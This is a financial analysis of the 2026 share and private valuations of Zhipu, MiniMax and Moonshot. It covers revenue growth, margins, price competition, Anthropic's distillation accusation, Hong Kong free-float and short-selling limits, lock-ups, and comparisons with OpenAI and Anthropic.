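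Growth of 145% a year is extraordinary, but Anthropic has grown faster. Its ARR rose from $100 million in 2023 to $14 billion in February 2026, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. MiniMax and Zhipu also started well. In the first six months of 2026, MiniMax earned 60% of the $194 million it needed for the year, and Sacra puts its annualised revenue in August at $800 million. Zhipu's API business earned about $133 million in August, more than the whole company earned in 2025.

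Profit is much further off. At its gross margin for the first half of 2026, MiniMax would need about $3.3 billion of revenue a year to cover research spending at the rate of those six months. Its August revenue, annualized, was a quarter of that. Zhipu would need about $2.4 billion and had reached two-thirds of that. Neither figure includes marketing or administration, and both assume that research spending stops growing. At Zhipu, research spending rose by about 540 million yuan from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu, while gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan.

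The multiple of sales that is reasonable also depends on margins. At $7 billion of revenue and an 18% gross margin, MiniMax would have about $1.3 billion a year in gross profit to cover all other costs, including research. A valuation of $70 billion, or 10 times sales, would be 56 times that gross profit. MiniMax would need a much higher gross margin than it has now for that price to be reasonable.

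The example also assumes that the company issues no new shares, but MiniMax increased its share count by 11% in July 2026. An investor who bought in March would now need the company to be worth about $78 billion, with $7.8 billion of revenue, to earn the same return.

### The electric-car comparison

In a late-February Reuters Breakingviews column, *China's AI labs careen towards EV-style crunch*, Mak argued that Zhipu and MiniMax would fare like China's electric-car makers. Nio listed in New York in 2018 at about 6 times the previous year's sales. Its shares rose tenfold and then fell by more than 90%, as carmakers cut prices to win customers and losses grew. Xpeng's Hong Kong shares had fallen 60% since 2021, and Li Auto's had fallen 40%.

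Zhipu and MiniMax started from much higher prices than Nio. At their offer prices, Zhipu was worth about 62 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax about 82 times. By the time Mak wrote, both were worth more than 100 times analysts' revenue forecasts for the next twelve months.

A price war could hurt these companies much as it hurt the carmakers. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a language model uses computing power each time it answers, just as every car needs steel and a battery. Gross margins of 18% and 26% look more like a manufacturer's than a software company's.

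Their largest competitors, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, can pay for cheap AI with profits from shopping, advertising and games, while Zhipu and MiniMax have no other business to support them. Alibaba spent more than $400 million on giveaways to attract users to its Qwen chatbot over the Lunar New Year, about five times MiniMax's revenue for 2025. Sacra reports that ByteDance has cut the price of its API to $0.02 per million tokens, compared with the $0.15 MiniMax charged for input to its standard M2.5.

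DeepSeek put further pressure on prices in the spring. It released its V4 model with a 75% discount until May 5 and cut its charge for repeated input by 90%. This especially lowered the cost of agent work, which had driven MiniMax's growth. AllMind's *Zhipu, Minimax shares sink further as DeepSeek spurs competition concerns* reports that MiniMax's shares fell 10% and Zhipu's 3.4%, and that Tencent had also just introduced a flagship model.

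### Chips and cash

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips, and Zhipu was short of computing power from February. On February 21 it appealed to chip suppliers in China and abroad for help. It also admitted that it had been too slow to give customers GLM-5 and had not explained its usage limits clearly. Lv and Zhang cite analysts who thought this had turned investors against the company. Its shares fell sharply on the next trading day but recovered 15.9% the following morning.

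The shortage limited how much Zhipu could sell. To meet demand, the company has been moving work to Chinese chips. It says GLM models run about as efficiently on these as on the best foreign chips. If that holds for its largest models, Zhipu can keep growing without American hardware, though it would still compete with every other Chinese AI company for domestic chips.

Both companies also need outside money. Zhipu began and ended 2025 with about 2.26 billion yuan ($331 million) in cash, but only because investors put in roughly 2.5 billion yuan during the year. Its listing then raised 4.5 billion yuan, including the sale of extra shares afterward. The cash and listing proceeds would cover just over two years of losses at the 2025 rate. Mak estimated about three years, based on monthly spending. Zhipu could also draw on 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit.

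MiniMax was richer, with $1.05 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025 and $1.32 billion in June 2026. But in those six months it raised about $700 million from its listing and borrowed another $98 million, so it must have paid out about $500 million, far more than its adjusted loss of $293 million. An increase of $249 million in prepayments and similar assets explains much of the difference.

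In July MiniMax raised about $2 billion more. It sold HK$9.5 billion of new shares at HK$268 each, a fraction of the March price, and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares at HK$335. The bonds pay no interest and come due in 2027. If the shares stay below HK$335 until then, MiniMax will probably have to repay the bonds in cash. In June The Bamboo Works, a publication covering Chinese companies, had argued that MiniMax and Zhipu probably couldn't fund the next stage of competition from their own income.

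### Higher prices, lower costs and customers abroad

Optimists could point out that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% during this supposed price war and customers kept buying. Zhipu's cost of processing a token also fell by 80% in the first half of the year, according to iFeng.

Zhipu's API gross margin was 24.6%, far better than in the first half of 2025, when the API business roughly broke even before research costs. But the accounts imply a margin of about 22% for the second half of 2025, so it rose by only two or three points while prices rose and processing costs fell. If customers had paid 83% more for every token and each token had cost 80% less to process, almost all of the API revenue would have become gross profit.

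This may be because the 80% fall came late in the half-year, or because Zhipu paid for computing capacity before customers needed it. In either case, margins could rise later in 2026. But fixed-fee subscriptions and low charges for repeated text probably held margins down too, and they would continue to do so because they come with the kind of work that was driving Zhipu's growth.

MiniMax had a different defence against Chinese price cuts, because it made 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. Foreign customers are more likely to compare its prices with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much higher. MiniMax's revenue abroad more than tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $71 million. But mainland revenue grew even faster, so the foreign share fell to 61% and MiniMax became more exposed to the competition that Mak described.

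Goldman Sachs reported that MiniMax was aiming for $1 billion of ARR. Reaching that target in 2026 would put the company well ahead of the $35 billion example, in which its annual revenue does not pass $1 billion until 2028. The August figure of $800 million suggests that the target was realistic. But meeting it would not necessarily make MiniMax profitable, since its adjusted loss doubled in the first half of 2026 even as its sales almost quadrupled. Zhipu expects to become profitable as its revenue grows and its operations become more efficient, but has not said when, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

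### Anthropic's distillation accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of using its Claude models to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

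Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said technical data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior employees. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax both concentrated on coding and tool use, which agents depend on.

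Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the account records. It also competes with the three companies, has long supported tighter export controls, and argued for them again in the same post. None of the accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much Claude contributed to the Chinese models. Even if each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges had contained 10,000 tokens, they would have totaled about 0.2% of the 15 trillion tokens in K2.5's additional training. But companies teach skills such as coding in later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can make a large difference.

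The accusation raised doubts for investors about what the companies were worth. If MiniMax and Moonshot had relied on Claude to catch up, they could fall behind again once Anthropic blocked them, or have to spend more on their own research. Their low development costs would then be a poor guide to future costs. The accusation also gave American officials a reason to restrict the companies' access to chips or customers.

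Shareholders did not seem worried at first. MiniMax's shares were up 5.5% late the next morning, although they may just have been recovering from a fall of more than 13% the day before. Within three weeks, Moonshot was seeking to raise money at an $18 billion valuation.

The dispute spread to governments in July, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's answers. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers made the same objection, and some also praised K3's technical innovations.

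According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a leading model in 15 days deserved a world record. The dates make it unlikely that K3 depended heavily on Fable 5, but they are not evidence against the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models.

China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax among them. The ministry called the charges groundless and promised countermeasures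 if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Zhipu's experience suggests that a company can grow under some American restrictions. It had been on a US trade list since January 2025, yet its revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier. Measures that stopped foreign customers from buying Chinese models would be a greater threat to MiniMax, which still earned most of its revenue abroad.

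## Did a shortage of tradable shares push prices up?

Until July 2026, investors could freely trade only about 4% of Zhipu's shares and 5% of MiniMax's. This probably raised both prices, because it made them very sensitive to new buyers and hard for sceptics to push down. But just as few of Zhipu's shares were tradable between mid-January and early February, when its price barely changed, so the shortage amplified investors' enthusiasm without causing it.

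### A small float and a large market value

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares priced at HK$100 each, so its market capitalisation is HK$10 billion. Its founders and early backers have agreed not to sell 96 million of them. New investors want to buy 1 million shares, a quarter of the 4 million that can trade. If the price has to reach HK$150 before enough owners agree to sell, the buyers spend at most HK$150 million, but the market capitalisation rises by HK$5 billion because the new price also applies to the 96 million locked shares.

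Without the lock-up, the buyers would have needed only 1% of the tradable shares, and any founder willing to sell at HK$105 could have sold to them. The price would probably have risen much less.

Lee's *From scarcity to execution* put Zhipu's freely tradable shares at about 11.74 million in June, or 2.6% of the company, while HSBC estimated 4%. Lee's figure probably leaves out the roughly 5.6 million extra shares that the underwriters sold on top of the original offering. Adding them gives 17.3 million freely tradable shares, or 3.9%.

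On February 6, just before Zhipu's steepest rise, those 17.3 million shares were worth about HK$3.5 billion ($450 million). Over the next seven sessions, the company's market capitalisation grew by about HK$233 billion ($30 billion). That figure counts all 446 million of Zhipu's shares, but Lee's figures imply that only about 216 million were H shares, the class that mainland Chinese companies list in Hong Kong. The rest, more than half of the total, could not have traded there even without a lock-up.

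In May, Zhipu's market capitalisation rose by nearly HK$400 billion on about HK$31 billion of trading in its shares, or almost HK$13 for every HK$1 traded. The HK$31 billion overstates the new money invested, because the same share can be traded many times and every purchase is also a sale. At the May 29 peak of HK$1,993 a share, the free float was worth about HK$35 billion, while the company's market capitalisation was more than HK$880 billion.

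A small float also magnifies falls, such as Zhipu's 22.8% drop on February 23. A small float can therefore explain why the price swung so much, but not why it stayed high. For the price to stay high, optimists must have had more influence on it than pessimists.

### Why short sellers did not bring prices down

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can bet against it by short selling. The short seller borrows shares from an owner for a fee, sells them, and later buys the same number to return. If the price has fallen, the short seller keeps the difference, minus the fee. These extra sales usually help hold down a price that has risen too far.

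Short sellers need shares to borrow, and few Zhipu or MiniMax shares were available. *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*, a May 14 Bloomberg report by Yu and Vishnoi, includes HSBC's estimates of the free float and borrowing costs provided by the data firm S3 Partners.

| | MiniMax | Zhipu | Ordinary liquid shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free float | 5% | 4% | – |
| Further shares due for release in early July | 65% | 6% | – |
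| Yearly cost of borrowing shares | About 39% | About 27% | 0.25% |

At these rates, an investor who borrowed HK$1 million of MiniMax shares for six months would pay about HK$195,000 if the share price stayed the same. The price would have to fall by almost a fifth for the investor to break even. Borrowing the same value of ordinary liquid shares for six months would cost HK$1,250.

Short sellers faced a greater danger than the borrowing fee, because the price might double before it fell. The fee alone would not have deterred someone who thought MiniMax was worth a quarter of its price. Someone who sold borrowed Zhipu shares at HK$622 on March 17 and bought them back at the May peak of HK$1,993 would have lost more than twice the money the sale had brought in. Lenders can also recall their shares early, which may force a short seller to buy at a bad time.

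Short positions amounted to less than 4% of each company's total shares, according to Yu and Vishnoi, but 4% of the total would be roughly as many shares as were free to trade. GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) records short sales of more than 900,000 MiniMax shares on April 24, over 5% of the free float in one day. By April 28 the daily figure was below 200,000. GMT Eight took the drop as a sign that investors had become less pessimistic, though short sellers may have run out of shares to borrow at a price they would pay.

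Investors had few other ways to bet against the two companies. Put warrants, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price and gain value when the share price falls, were scarce. Call warrants, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price and gain value when the share price rises, were more common. From late April, banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley issued at least 26 of them on each company. Put warrants may have been scarcer because a bank usually protects itself against a call warrant by buying the shares and against a put warrant by selling them short, which was expensive here. If so, the call warrants also added to demand for the few shares available.

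All these borrowing costs date from two months after the mid-March prices and may have been different in March. The warrants cannot have affected the March prices, because the banks had not yet issued them. But the free float was almost certainly the same, since the terms of the January listings determined it. KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* reports that 14 cornerstone investors committed HK$2.72 billion to MiniMax's offering, enough for 16.5 million shares at HK$165. The company sold about 33.6 million shares, including the underwriters' extra ones. That leaves 17.1 million, or 5.4% of the company, which agrees with HSBC's estimate. With so few shares in circulation, borrowing them was probably difficult in February and March too.

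### Why optimists set the price

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that limits on short selling can inflate a share's price. According to the summary of his argument in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981), the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors, the people who trade the share.

Suppose ten investors value a share at HK$100, HK$200 and so on up to HK$1,000, and each can afford one. If only two shares exist, the two investors with the highest valuations will buy them. The price will settle between HK$800, the most the third-highest bidder would pay, and HK$900. The average valuation is HK$550, but the other eight investors have no effect on the price once they have been outbid. If two of them could borrow the shares and sell them short, four investors would own a share and the price would fall to between HK$600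 and HK$700. Releasing more locked shares would also lower the price.

*Great Moments in Financial Economics* (Rubinstein, 2004) says Miller's idea requires that investors disagree and face significant barriers to short selling. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, 2006) tested these conditions together and found significant overvaluation in shares that met both. However, tests based on disagreement among analysts have not always supported Miller's idea.

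Investors disagreed about how much MiniMax was worth. Citic Securities' January valuation of HK$53 billion works out at about HK$170 a share. In late April, Citi set a target price of HK$1,330, based on 30 times the sales it expected in 2028, according to GMT Eight. MiniMax had grown quickly between the two estimates, but by less than the nearly eightfold difference between them.

### Float and the hope of resale

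Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), added the number of tradable shares to Miller's argument. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about a company's value, cannot sell short and dislike risk. If one group is much more optimistic, it ends up owning every tradable share. Otherwise the groups share them. The price is:

price = optimists' valuation − d, if the two valuations differ by more than d

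price = average valuation − d ÷ 2, otherwise

Here d is the discount the optimists demand for holding all the tradable shares themselves. It grows in proportion to the free float, because owning more of one company is riskier. It shrinks if investors can bear more risk.

Suppose the optimists value a share at HK$1,000 and the pessimists at HK$400, and d starts at HK$100. The table compares the price with what it would be if the pessimists could sell short freely.

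| Free float | d | Price without short selling | Price with short selling | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | HK$100 | HK$900 | HK$650 | HK$250 |
| Three times as large | HK$300 | HK$700 | HK$550 | HK$150 |
| Six times as large | HK$600 | HK$400 | HK$400 | None |

A larger float lowers the price even when short selling is easy, because investors want a discount for taking on more risk. It also removes the overpricing, because optimists no longer hold all the shares and pessimists start buying.

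Investors may also pay more than they think a share is worth because they hope to sell it later to someone more optimistic. In the model, this happens even if both groups of investors start with the same opinion. Each group trusts different news too much, so one will probably become more optimistic later and buy from the other. With a small float, a modest difference of opinion is enough for one group to buy out the other, so the chance to resell is worth more.

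Hong and colleagues simulated the end of a lock-up. In the version where current disagreement and the hope of resale contributed equally to the overpricing, increasing the free float by 50% reduced the price by 5%, tripling it reduced the price by 51%, and quadrupling it reduced the price by 76%. These figures assume, to match the dot-com bubble, that fundamentals accounted for only a fifth of the starting price. They illustrate how sharply a price can react and are not forecasts for Zhipu or MiniMax. The effect also depends on investors having a limited appetite for risk, because the size of the float would hardly matter if plenty of them were willing to buy the extra shares at nearly the same price.

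On this theory, the end of the lock-ups in July threatened MiniMax's share price more than Zhipu's, because MiniMax's free float was due to grow from 5% to about 70% of the company, and Zhipu's from 4% to about 10%. Both share prices had already fallen by about half in the two weeks to June 12, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026).

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from mainland China. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong of several dozen companies there that had two classes of shares between 1994 and 2000. Only domestic investors could own A shares and only foreigners could trade B shares, but the two classes carried the same rights. A shares cost five times as much on average and changed hands five times as often. The price gap was smaller at companies with more tradable A shares.

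This comparison isolates the effect unusually well because owners of both share classes had a claim on the same profits. However, the mainland market had strict limits on short selling and many inexperienced investors. Short selling was possible in Hong Kong in 2026, though expensive, so the effect there was probably weaker.

*When a Master Dies* (Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman, 2020) found a similar pattern in art. An artist's early death means that fewer works will ever come onto the market, and in the study it permanently raised prices by 54.7% and the volume of resales by 63.2%.

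### The dot-com lock-ups

The closest precedent is the American internet bubble. Internet shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of those gains by the end of the year. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), linked the fall to the end of lock-ups, which freed almost $300 billion of shares for sale by the summer of 2000.

Ofek and Richardson showed that internet shares were harder to sell short than others. American short sellers leave the proceeds of their sale with the lender as a deposit and earn interest on it, but lenders of scarce shares pay them less. The interest rate was about one percentage point lower for internet shares on average, and even for those that were hardest to borrow, it was typically five or six points lower. Zhipu and MiniMax shares cost far more to borrow, at 27% and 39% a year.

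Small investors also seem to have driven many of the first-day gains. The median internet share rose 125% on its first day when large trades, which usually involve institutions, made up an unusually small part of the trading, and 27% when they made up a larger part. MiniMax's first-day gain of 109%, after hundreds of thousands of small investors had applied for shares, resembles the gains in the first group, but Zhipu's 13% does not, although its free float was just as small.

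Ofek and Richardson also found that the average internet share fell 4.1% relative to an index of internet companies over the last five trading days of its lock-up, and another 3.3% over the next ten. Insiders kept selling for months, and prices tended to fall slightly after each sale.

For lock-ups in the period before the March 2000 crash, Ofek and Richardson estimate a much larger longer-term effect, a fall of about a third relative to the index. This mostly reflects how exceptionally well the shares had done before the lock-ups ended. They beat the index by 0.23% a day in the six months before and by 0.01% a day in the six months after, so they mostly stopped outperforming other internet shares. After the crash, this difference disappeared.

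The explanation also requires the locked-up owners to be less optimistic than the buyers. MiniMax's private investors had good reason to take some profit, since by mid-March shares bought in its last private round were worth almost nine times their purchase price. But Lee points out that it is not unusual for a first big lock-up to end after six months, and that it matters more whether shareholders have a compelling reason to sell.

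### Few other companies to buy

Investors also had few suitable companies to choose from, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private and most large Chinese models belonged to technology giants. A manager at Fosun Asset Management told Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) that this scarcity had added to the excitement about Zhipu and MiniMax and raised the risk of mispricing.

The extra amount investors pay for this reason is called a scarcity premium. It can persist after a lock-up ends, because releasing more Zhipu shares does not give investors a similar company to buy. New listings would reduce the premium. Yu and Vishnoi reported that HSBC's analysts expected this to happen if Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan went public.

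Many small investors who applied for MiniMax's shares in the offering received none. If 300,000 of them had each bought just one 20-share lot once trading began, they would have needed 6 million shares, more than a third of the free float.

### Index funds and mainland investors

Index funds were another predictable group of buyers. They own whatever shares are in a stock market index, so a company that joins the index gains new shareholders almost automatically. Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on June 8. Zhang and Arcibal noted in *China AI firms Zhipu, MiniMax to join Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech* that investors had criticised the index for missing the AI boom.

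In April, Morgan Stanley estimated that Zhipu and MiniMax could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the Hang Seng Tech Index, which would lead funds to buy $1.25–1.75 billion of their shares. Wu reported in *Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone* that the initial weights were only 0.53% for Zhipu and 0.36% for MiniMax. On Morgan Stanley's assumptions, funds would then buy about $220 million. The weights were probably low because the index counts only freely tradable shares.

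The two companies' free floats were together worth about $4 billion at that day's closing prices. The purchases Morgan Stanley had forecast would have taken up between a third and almost half of those shares, but the initial weights implied purchases of only about a twentieth. MiniMax's shares fell 8.4% on the day they joined the index and Zhipu's rose 1.3%, while the index fell 2.7%. Investors who had bought early hoping to sell to index funds would have found less demand than they expected.

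Mainland Chinese investors were a potentially larger group of buyers. They can buy approved Hong Kong shares through Stock Connect, which links the Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. Zhipu joined Stock Connect on June 8, but MiniMax had to wait until August 6 because one class of its shares carries more votes than the other. MiniMax disclosed these "weighted voting rights" in its listing notice.

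Companies like this must pass extra tests before they can first join Stock Connect. Under criteria the three exchanges agreed in 2019, a company must have been listed for six months plus 20 trading days, according to Caixin (2019). It also needs an average market capitalisation of at least HK$20 billion over 183 days, which MiniMax easily exceeded. MiniMax listed on January 9, so its six months ended on July 9, and the twentieth trading day after that was August 6.

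Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026) reported that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 22.8%, to HK$311.60, on the day they joined. Investors could have worked out that date months in advance, so such a large rise suggests that many had waited until mainland investors could buy the shares.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was in Stock Connect in February or March, so buying through it cannot explain their rise in those months. On February 20, mainland markets were closed for the Lunar New Year and Hong Kong shares generally fell. Among the day's ten most heavily traded shares listed in Interactive Brokers' *Hong Kong Slides On Lack of Mainland Buyers* (2026), Zhipu gained 42.7%, MiniMax gained 14.5% and the other eight fell. Early buyers may still have hoped to resell to mainland investors later, which is the kind of speculation Hong and colleagues describe.

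### The limits of the explanation

Zhipu's free float stayed at about 4% from January to early July. In that time, its share price was flat for almost four weeks and then more than tripled in seven sessions. Because the float did not change, it cannot explain when the rise began. Investors also needed a reason to buy, such as GLM-5 or the OpenClaw boom, and the shortage of shares then made their buying raise the price more. Float also does not explain why MiniMax was worth more than Zhipu in mid-March, since a slightly larger proportion of MiniMax's shares was tradable.

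Moonshot had no publicly traded shares, so sceptics could not sell it short and could only stay away. Its private rounds therefore met one of Miller's conditions. But this was also true in 2024 and most of 2025, when its valuation barely moved.

The shortage in Hong Kong could affect Moonshot only because investors priced it by comparison with Zhipu and MiniMax. In January and February they valued Moonshot at about a third of the two companies' average market capitalisation. At that ratio, if the shortage had inflated the average by $9 billion, it would have added about $3 billion to Moonshot's valuation. But if Moonshot listed, investors could buy shares in another model developer, which would reduce the scarcity premium in Zhipu's and MiniMax's prices.

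## Were they cheap or expensive compared with OpenAI and Anthropic?

In mid-March 2026, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu were roughly five times as expensive as OpenAI and Anthropic relative to their sales. The three Chinese companies were worth about $95 billion together, counting Moonshot at its asking price. That was 8% of the two American companies' combined valuation of $1.22 trillion, but the Chinese companies had only about 1.5% as much in sales.

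### The five companies in mid-March

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private. On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. It reported "run-rate revenue", another name for ARR, of $14 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27 at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, or $840 billion post-money.

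When the round closed on March 31, OpenAI (2026) put its revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion in ARR. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* gave a slightly higher figure for the end of February, so OpenAI probably rounded down.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarises a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed. OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). If those were year-end rates and sales grew steadily between them, OpenAI's revenue for the year was about $12–13 billion.

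The table values Zhipu and MiniMax at their March 17 closing prices. Zhipu's ARR includes the $250 million from its API business and $78 million for its on-premises work.

| | Value | 2025 revenue | Value ÷ 2025 revenue | ARR | Value ÷ ARR | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $840 billion | $12–13 billion (estimate) | 65–70 | $24 billion | 35 | 3.3 times (ARR) |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $4.6 billion | 83 | $14 billion | 27 | 12 times (revenue) |
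| MiniMax | $41.5 billion | $79 million | 525 | More than $150 million | 277 | 2.6 times (revenue) |
| Zhipu | $35.5 billion | $106 million | 335 | $328 million | 108 | 2.3 times (revenue) |
| Moonshot | $18 billion (sought) | Not published | – | More than $100 million | 180 | Not known |

The Chinese companies rank differently by total valuation than by valuation relative to revenue. MiniMax had the highest valuation and was also the most expensive per dollar of sales. Moonshot was worth half as much as Zhipu but cost much more per dollar of ARR.

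ARR figures need some checking because each company defines its own. Companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes use recent bookings instead, according to Augment Pulse. The American figures hold up well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, or about $1.6 billion a month, more than the $1.2 billion a month that an ARR of $14 billion implies. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, according to a report cited by Augment Pulse. Zhipu's half-year accounts also support its ARR, but Moonshot has published nothing to check its figure against.

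Anthropic's accounting may make its sales look larger than another method would. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that nearly half its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company can count such a sale at the full price the customer pays or only at what it keeps after the marketplace takes its share. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* suggests that Anthropic counts the full price and that its net sales may be 25–30% lower. On that basis, its valuation would be 36–39 times ARR, a multiple slightly above OpenAI's but still about a third of Zhipu's.

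OpenAI's $840 billion valuation includes money it had not yet received. Amazon had made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026). Excluding that $35 billion lowers OpenAI's multiple from 35 to about 34. Gornall and Strebulaev found that private valuations also tend to overstate what ordinary shares are worth. Correcting for that would make the American companies look even cheaper beside Zhipu and MiniMax.

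### Moonshot at 180 times ARR

The $18 billion valuation Moonshot sought was 180 times an ARR of $100 million. The true multiple could be a little lower, because ARR was "more than" $100 million. But if the $18 billion was pre-money and Moonshot raised the full $1 billion it wanted, its post-money multiple would be 190. The multiples for the American companies are also post-money.

According to Gu and colleagues, investors valued Moonshot at $8 billion in a deal that closed in late February, while Bloomberg put the valuation at $10 billion. Moonshot's ARR had just reached $100 million, so investors paid 80 to 100 times ARR. Within weeks, Moonshot was seeking a valuation of 180 times ARR, with about the same sales.

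At Anthropic's multiple of 27 times ARR, Moonshot would have been worth $2.7 billion, less than investors had valued it at in December. To be worth $18 billion at that multiple, Moonshot would have needed an ARR of about $660 million.

Investors could still have done well at the higher price if Moonshot's sales grew faster than Anthropic's. Leaving aside new share issues, an investor's return depends on sales growth and on how the multiple changes:

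final value ÷ price paid = growth in sales × (final multiple ÷ multiple paid)

If the two companies eventually trade at the same multiple, Moonshot's sales must grow by 6.6 times the factor that Anthropic's do to give the same return. If Anthropic's sales doubled every year for five years, they would grow 32-fold. Moonshot's would have to grow 212-fold, or by a factor of 2.9 each year, which would take its ARR to about $21 billion.

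Moonshot's ARR doubled between early March and April, but Anthropic was growing at a similar pace from a far larger base. Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28 that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month, 3.4 times the February figure, or a doubling about every seven weeks.

Moonshot looks less expensive when compared with Anthropic at an earlier stage. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024. Its run-rate revenue has since grown more than tenfold a year, so that revenue must have been below $140 million then, and the valuation at least 130 times as large. Moonshot's price was therefore not unusual for a company of its size that investors thought might become a leader.

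Those early investors in Anthropic did very well. Over the next two years its valuation grew 21-fold and its sales at least 100-fold, so the multiple fell to 27. But Anthropic is an example chosen after it succeeded. Moonshot's investors could not know whether it would grow as fast, and it had more competitors than Anthropic did in 2024.

### How fast the prices rose

The Chinese valuations rose faster than the American ones that winter. Moonshot's rose 4.2-fold in two and a half months, while Zhipu's rose 5.4-fold and MiniMax's 6.4-fold from their January offer values.

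OpenAI's valuation passed $500 billion in October 2025, according to Thurrott. Its pre-money valuation in February 2026 was $730 billion, 46% higher. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in a September 2025 funding round, according to Galileo Research (2026). Five months later, its pre-money valuation was $350 billion, 91% higher.

Anthropic's faster rise came in the spring. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at $965 billion post-money, so investors valued the existing company at $900 billion, 2.4 times as much as in February. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a March 2025 round at $61.5 billion, which means Anthropic's post-money valuation rose almost 16-fold in just under 15 months.

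Anthropic's valuation took almost nine months to rise from $183 billion to $900 billion, according to the dates of its funding rounds, though Gu and colleagues write that it took less than three. Even the rise from February's $380 billion took three and a half months. Moonshot's fourfold rise was therefore much quicker than Anthropic's fivefold one, although their article could give the impression that the two happened at about the same speed.

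Anthropic's sales also grew faster than its valuation, so its multiple fell from 27 times ARR in February to about 21 times in May. Between January and March, by contrast, Zhipu's and MiniMax's valuations grew faster than their sales, so investors were paying more for each dollar of sales.

### Bloomberg's ratios for May

On May 14, Yu and Vishnoi gave price-to-sales ratios of slightly over 600 for MiniMax and 410 for Zhipu, compared with 1.2 for the Hang Seng Tech Index. The MiniMax and Zhipu figures appear to be swapped.

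Yu and Vishnoi also reported that MiniMax's shares had risen by about 400% since its debut and Zhipu's by about 860%. Measured from the offer prices, that gives roughly HK$825 for MiniMax and HK$1,116 for Zhipu. The ratios to 2025 revenue are then:

MiniMax: HK$825 × 314 million shares = HK$259 billion ($33 billion); $33 billion ÷ $79 million = about 420

Zhipu: HK$1,116 × 446 million shares = HK$498 billion ($64 billion); $64 billion ÷ $106 million = about 600

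These results almost match Bloomberg's numbers if the company names are swapped. The correction matters because MiniMax was the more expensive company in March, but Zhipu was more expensive by May.

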